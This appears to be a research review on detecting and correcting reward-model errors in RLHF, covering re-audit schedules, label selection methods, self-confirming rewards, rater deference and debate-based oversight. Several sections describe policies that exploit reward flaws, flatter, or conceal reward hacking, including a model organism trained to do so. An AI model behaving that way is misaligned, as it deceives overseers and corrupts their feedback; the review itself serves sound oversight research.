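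Group-robust weights have a theoretical advantage that the classifier experiments don't measure. If the reward model's average error is at most ε in every group of responses, it is also at most ε in any mixture of those groups. A policy can shift between groups without exceeding that limit, so the engineer doesn't have to predict which groups it will favour. The limit no longer holds if the policy shifts towards unusual responses within a group, such as extremely long answers in a group labelled "longer". The limit also depends on correct labels.

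Some researchers change the reward model instead of the weights. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations to the reward model, so its scores can adapt as the policy changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward from a small number of non-negative factors, which should discourage shortcuts such as length. Both papers report less overoptimisation. Neither method adds a new source of correct labels, so a consistent rater bias could still look like a real preference.

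### Is reweighting worth the trouble?

The best argument for reweighting is that it reuses labels the developer already has. Ackermann and colleagues' three-round procedure needed no new feedback and took 653 minutes on eight processors, compared with 549 for PPO. Developers may also use a reward model much smaller than the policy, as they did in training a 6.9-billion-parameter policy against a 1-billion-parameter reward model. A small model is less likely to fit preferences everywhere, so it makes sense to direct its limited capacity to the current responses. When the policy has moved only as far as best-of-4, the effective sample size after reweighting is still almost a fifth of the number of pairs.

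Part of the argument against reweighting is that new labels would cost little. When the policy has moved as far as best-of-16, 15,000 reweighted pairs carry about as much information as 220 new pairs from the current policy, which would cost $110 to label at the earlier price of 50 cents each. For best-of-64, the equivalent is 14 labels, or $7. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the old data, because the reward model also learns general features from them that remain useful. But careful raters could label the new pairs and correct the errors that importance weights would preserve.

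## Checking feedback again while the model trains

The audit described earlier checks the labels once, on responses from the original policy. Training then moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, so a dataset that passed the audit can still produce a reward that fails partway through the run. To catch this, careful raters have to keep judging the policy's newest outputs.

### A working schedule

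Before training begins, the auditor divides a set of prompts into repair prompts and stopping prompts. Only labels on responses to the repair prompts can go into the reward model's training data.

The time between checks should depend on how far the policy has moved, measured by the distance d in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation formulas. If similar runs have peaked at a known d, a developer who saves a checkpoint (a copy of the policy) at every quarter of that distance will have one close enough to the peak to keep about 98% of the gain. A developer with no earlier runs for comparison should check more often.

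Each check has four steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 200 repair prompts. The auditor keeps the response with the highest reward and one chosen at random.
2. The current policy and the last accepted checkpoint each write one response to 200 stopping prompts.
3. Raters compare the two responses in every pair, using the written standard behind the trusted set. They see the responses in random order, without the scores or any sign of which policy wrote which.
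4. The auditor compares their labels with the reward model's predictions, overall and for each suspected bias.

The repair pairs show whether a high score still indicates a better response. Averaging σ(g) over the pairs gives the reward model's predicted win rate for its top-scoring responses. If the predicted rate is 85% and the raters prefer those responses 80% of the time, the reward is still useful. If the raters prefer them only 50% of the time, the scores no longer indicate quality. If top-scoring responses win 75% of the time when they are the shorter of the two, but 40% when they are the longer, that suggests length bias.

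The stopping pairs show whether the policy is still improving. Excluding ties, 114 or more wins out of 200 put the entire 95% Wilson interval above 50%, and 86 or fewer put it entirely below.

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| The current policy wins at least 114 of 200 stopping pairs, and the reward model's predictions are close to the raters' verdicts | Accept the checkpoint and continue |
| It wins 87 to 113 | Pause, and label 200 more pairs from unused stopping prompts |
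| It wins 86 or fewer | Stop, and return to the last accepted checkpoint |
| The reward model misjudges one kind of response, and the original labels for that kind are also wrong | Relabel those training pairs, retrain the reward model and resume from the last accepted checkpoint |
| The reward model misjudges one kind of response, but the original labels are right or there are none | Label new pairs of that kind from the current policy, then retrain and resume |
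| Careful raters cannot establish which response is right | Stop rewarding that kind of output until there is a better way to judge it |

A policy with a true win rate of 60% will pass the first test about 83% of the time. A policy that is only as good as the last checkpoint has a 3% chance of a needless rollback at each check, or about a 25% chance of at least one over ten checks. A needless rollback wastes some computing time, but this is usually less harmful than continuing to train through a real decline.

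The stopping labels are no longer a reliable test once anyone trains on them. A reward model that has learned the verdicts on 200 pairs will agree with the raters about those pairs at the next check, even if it still misjudges similar responses. Using the labels to choose between checkpoints also makes them less reliable, though more slowly. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each has an independent sampling error of 3.5 percentage points, the best-looking one will appear about 5 points better than it is. The developer should therefore reserve a final set of prompts for testing the finished policy. The stopping labels should also come from a different source than the reward. In the GPT-4o case, user ratings contributed both to the reward and to the trial that helped clear the model for release.

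Each check needs 400 comparisons. At the earlier price of 50 cents a label, ten checks would cost $2,000, although careful raters would charge more.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Many labels on random outputs only confirm what the reward model already predicts. In *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to choose outputs whose labels will be more informative. They train three versions of a reward model, use the average score to train the policy, and store the responses it writes during training. They select the half of these responses on which the three scores vary most, and from those they keep the half with the highest influence scores. An influence score here measures how closely a response's training gradient matches the average gradient on a set of validation examples.

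GPT-4 rates the remaining quarter of the responses from 1 to 5. Because each reward model has its own scale, the researchers convert a rating of 1 to the 20th percentile of that model's scores, 2 to the 40th, and so on, with 5 becoming the model's highest score. They retrain the reward models to predict these values, then train the policy again.

The researchers trained the policies on Anthropic-HH using reward models with 2 billion parameters. The table gives the average score that a larger reward model assigned to these policies.

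| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no new labels | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| PPO, random quarter relabelled | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Retrained reward models, random quarter relabelled | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Selected quarter relabelled | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Choosing the responses mattered far more than relabelling a quarter of them at random. But Sun and colleagues took their validation examples from the dataset's test sets and appear to report results on the same sets, so the comparison may favour their method.

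They also flipped 20% of the original labels at random. Their method then scored 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.73 for harmlessness, while PPO scored 0.51 and 0.48. A separate comparison judged by GPT-4 is less convincing, because three of its four sets of win, tie and loss rates exactly match those from the test without flipped labels.

Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for conflict between the reward model and the policy. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response gets two standard scores, one for its reward r and one for its log-probability ln π. The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) is the distance between them:

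PACS = | (r − mean of r) / (s.d. of r) − (ln π − mean of ln π) / (s.d. of ln π) |.

A response whose reward is two standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is one below has a PACS of 3. A second measure covers all N responses to the prompt:

K-T = (C − D) / [N(N − 1) / 2].

C is the number of pairs of responses that the reward model and the policy rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite order. Liu and colleagues call this measure the Kendall-Tau (K-T) distance, although a higher value means more agreement. They send a prompt's responses for labelling if K-T is below one threshold and the average PACS is above another. If there are more candidates than the budget allows, they label those with the highest PACS first. They then refine the reward model with the new labels and use it to train the policy, and can repeat the cycle until the budget runs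 out.

To test this, the researchers deliberately made a biased proxy. They trained the starting policy on seven of the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF and a small reward model on eight, with one category in common. In a second test, they trained the policy and reward model on different parts of Anthropic's helpfulness data. A stronger reward model for each task supplied the new labels and scored the final policies.

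| New labels | Safety (lower is safer) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Lowest PACS threshold | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| Random, same number | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| Highest PACS threshold | −2.90 | 3.36 |
| Random, same number | −0.64 | 1.03 |

Labeling high-conflict responses gave better results than labeling an equal number of random ones in every comparison, and also when GPT-4o supplied the labels. Raising the threshold improved the results while reducing the number of labels, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the strongest conflicts matter most. But results with random samples also improved as the samples shrank. Between the two thresholds, the safety score rose by 2.9 points with random samples and 4.5 with high-conflict ones, so something other than conflict explains much of that trend.

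Both methods can miss an error that all the models share. Three reward models fitted to the same length-biased labels will all overrate long answers, so their scores may differ little from one another. Liu and colleagues treat agreement between a strong policy and the reward as fairly safe, but a policy that already tends to flatter will agree with a reward model that scores flattery highly.

Conflict between the reward and the policy also fades as the policy learns to exploit an error. In the idealised solution described earlier, training changes a response's log-probability by a multiple of its reward, plus a constant. That multiple grows as the penalty for moving away from the starting policy weakens, so the policy's ranking of responses matches the reward's more closely. Liu and colleagues' procedure compares the reward with the newly trained policy in each round, so an error that the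 policy has learned to exploit may no longer appear as a conflict. Comparing the reward with the original policy as well would help detect such errors.

An auditor should spend some of the labelling budget on top-scoring outputs and a random sample, not all of it on uncertain or conflicting outputs. Top-scoring outputs show what the policy is learning to exploit, and only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common an error is.

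### Rewards that confirm themselves

Some developers avoid the cost of labels by letting the policy supply its own reward. For questions with definite answers, a common method is to have the policy answer each question several times and count the majority answer as correct. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can reinforce mistakes.

Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer 10 times in 16, the right answer 5 times and another wrong answer once. Majority voting gives the common mistake a reward of 1 and the right answer 0, so 15 of the 16 rewards are wrong. Training then makes the mistake more common, which increases its majority in the next vote. Rewarding each answer by its share of the 16 answers reduces the average reward error from 94% to 61%, but the common mistake still gets 0.63 and the right answer only 0.31.

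Tan and colleagues measured three properties of reward errors: their size, whether they favour wrong answers or penalise right ones, and how closely the reward follows the policy's confidence. They varied each property separately by planting errors in the rewards for arithmetic problems. Larger errors slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones, which agrees with the experiments on automatic checkers.

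They then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and tested it on six benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Language model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Share of matching answers | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Ensemble of two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
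| Known correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Tan and colleagues' remedy is an ensemble of two policies that pool their answers. When their combined confidence is low, the reward moves from the majority rule towards the softer rule, and training uses fewer copies of the majority answer. The results came close to those of training with known answers, but when the pooled majority was wrong, the average reward error was still 50.5%, compared with 65.5% without the selection step. Every method without known answers also reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at least once, so self-generated rewards can raise average accuracy while making some correct answers harder to find.

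The same loop could form in a repeated audit. If the policy or a closely related model supplies the trusted labels, agreement may grow from one check to the next only because the policy has become more confident.

### When raters cannot tell which answer is right

The schedule depends on people who can recognise the better response. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge an AI system that knows more than they do. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone first, then questioned GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model's direct answer was correct on three of them.

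Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but accepting its direct answer every time would have given 75%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports that the conversations raised the odds people assigned to the model's answer by an average factor of about 4.5 when the answer was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. On the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, people ended with the right answer 72 times. In 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, and in 40 the person had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together.

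Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They moved less towards the model's view and were more accurate when the model was wrong, though the second result comes from an exploratory analysis. Overall, they were not significantly more accurate than the other group, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate.

The main experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answers and reasoning, which they could check online, and half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its claims. The research questions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues say these results cover only simple forms of assistance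 and reveal little about stronger ones, such as multi-turn debates.

They also re-examined a 2022 study in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, conversations that led to correct answers averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for the others. This suggests that people gave their own answer when they already knew it and deferred to the model otherwise. That strategy catches the model's mistakes only when people know something the model does not.

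An auditor can measure this deference by planting outputs with known errors among the real ones, then use the share that raters catch to correct the observed error rate, as in the one-off audit. Raters should also commit to an answer before they see the model's.

However, the catch rate may fall during training. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose 10% of outputs contain an obvious error that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 10% contain a subtle error that they catch 10% of the time. The next table shows the result if training keeps only the outputs that reviewers approve.

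| Rounds of selection | True error rate | Share of errors that reviewers catch | Error rate that reviewers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 18% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 11% | 1% |

Reported errors fall by nine tenths, while real errors fall by about half. Reinforcement learning could produce a worse result, because it can make subtle errors more common if they earn extra approval. Reusing errors planted at the start of training would therefore overstate the catch rate later, so the auditor needs to plant new ones that resemble the policy's current mistakes.

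Bowkis and colleagues write about AI systems that do safety research, and they offer an argument rather than an experiment. They accept that human researchers also make mistakes that reviewers miss, and that many current AI errors are easy to catch. In most fields, later results expose the mistakes that survive review. The problem is greatest where an undetected mistake could cause serious harm before anyone can correct it.

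### Tolerating a small share of systematic errors

Even if nobody can find the remaining errors, it might be possible to limit their effect. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to do this in a debate between two AI systems. One system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, argues that it is false. They break the dispute into smaller questions, and a person answers some of them. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

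The proposal lets Bob choose a rule that picks out up to a share ε of the questions in μ. Whenever one of those questions comes up, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters can reason without limit, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such share. If ε is 1%, an argument that rests entirely on a kind of question making up 0.5% of μ will fail, because Bob can replace every answer to those questions.

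The guarantee depends on the choice of question distribution μ. People might be right on 99% of everyday questions and wrong on nearly every question that the debaters ask, if training has taught the debaters to ask questions from the other 1%. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but Irving points out that the limit on human error is still an assumption under either distribution.

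Bob also needs a way to state his rule, which could be far too large to write down. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking it whether to reject each answer. One could then sample questions from μ to check that the copy does not reject too many answers. But the copy would have to work out in advance which answers matter, and Irving doesn't yet know how to avoid that. He reports no experiments.

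In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. He also offered a pessimistic analogy, a debate about whether a particular computer program halts. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overwrite all of them.

Irving suggests two approaches in his reply. If larger or more expert teams can answer more accurately, their answers can help the developer estimate ε, provided the developer knows μ. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving concedes that the second option "isn't amazing", and he does not address the analogy.

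The first approach is a form of audit. If an expert team rechecked 300 random answers and found no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate would be about 1%. The audit can't detect mistakes that the experts also make. The second approach finds the largest ε that the developer's budget allows, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong. If that value is 1% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply.

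### Scoring a detection method when the true reward is known

In real training, nobody can count the errors that an audit missed. Anthropic's list of open problems therefore recommends testbeds where the true reward is known. Researchers can build a proxy with a chosen flaw, such as an extra 0.5 points for agreeing with the user, and train a policy on it. They give the detection method the proxy and the policy's outputs, but withhold the true reward and use it only to score the method.

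A testbed for the re-audit schedule would measure how much of the possible improvement in true reward a stopping rule keeps. Suppose the true reward starts at 0.50, peaks at 0.74 and falls to 0.40 if training continues. A rule that stops at 0.71 keeps 0.21 of a possible 0.24, or 88%. The researchers should also run the method with an accurate proxy and count the false alarms, since a rule that always stops early would otherwise look safe. For methods that flag labels, they can use the planted errors to calculate recall and the false positive rate, which they could not do with the filtering benchmark.

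Liu and colleagues' reward model with missing harm categories and Tan and colleagues' arithmetic problems are both testbeds of this kind. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward* uses a synthetic version of the party game Codenames, with simulated overseers whose flaws the researchers choose. It found that suitable oversight techniques could fully compensate for some of these flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker and one secure checker. Qwen models learned to exploit the flaws only very slowly unless the prompt asked them to, so a method could appear to prevent exploitation that would hardly have occurred anyway. To rule this out, researchers need to compare against a run without the method.

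Other testbeds measure whether people or models can find an existing flaw. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit reward model biases while concealing that it does so. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides solutions with annotated errors, which can be used to test whether assistance helps a reviewer notice them.

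A high score on a testbed is evidence only about the kinds of error the testbed's designers thought of. If a method finds all 26 known flaws, we can't conclude that it would find a 27th of a different kind, because the 26 are not a random sample of the errors in real feedback. Keeping some kinds of flaw secret from the method's developers makes the test harder and more informative, but the test still cannot include an error that everyone involved would mistake for a correct judgement.
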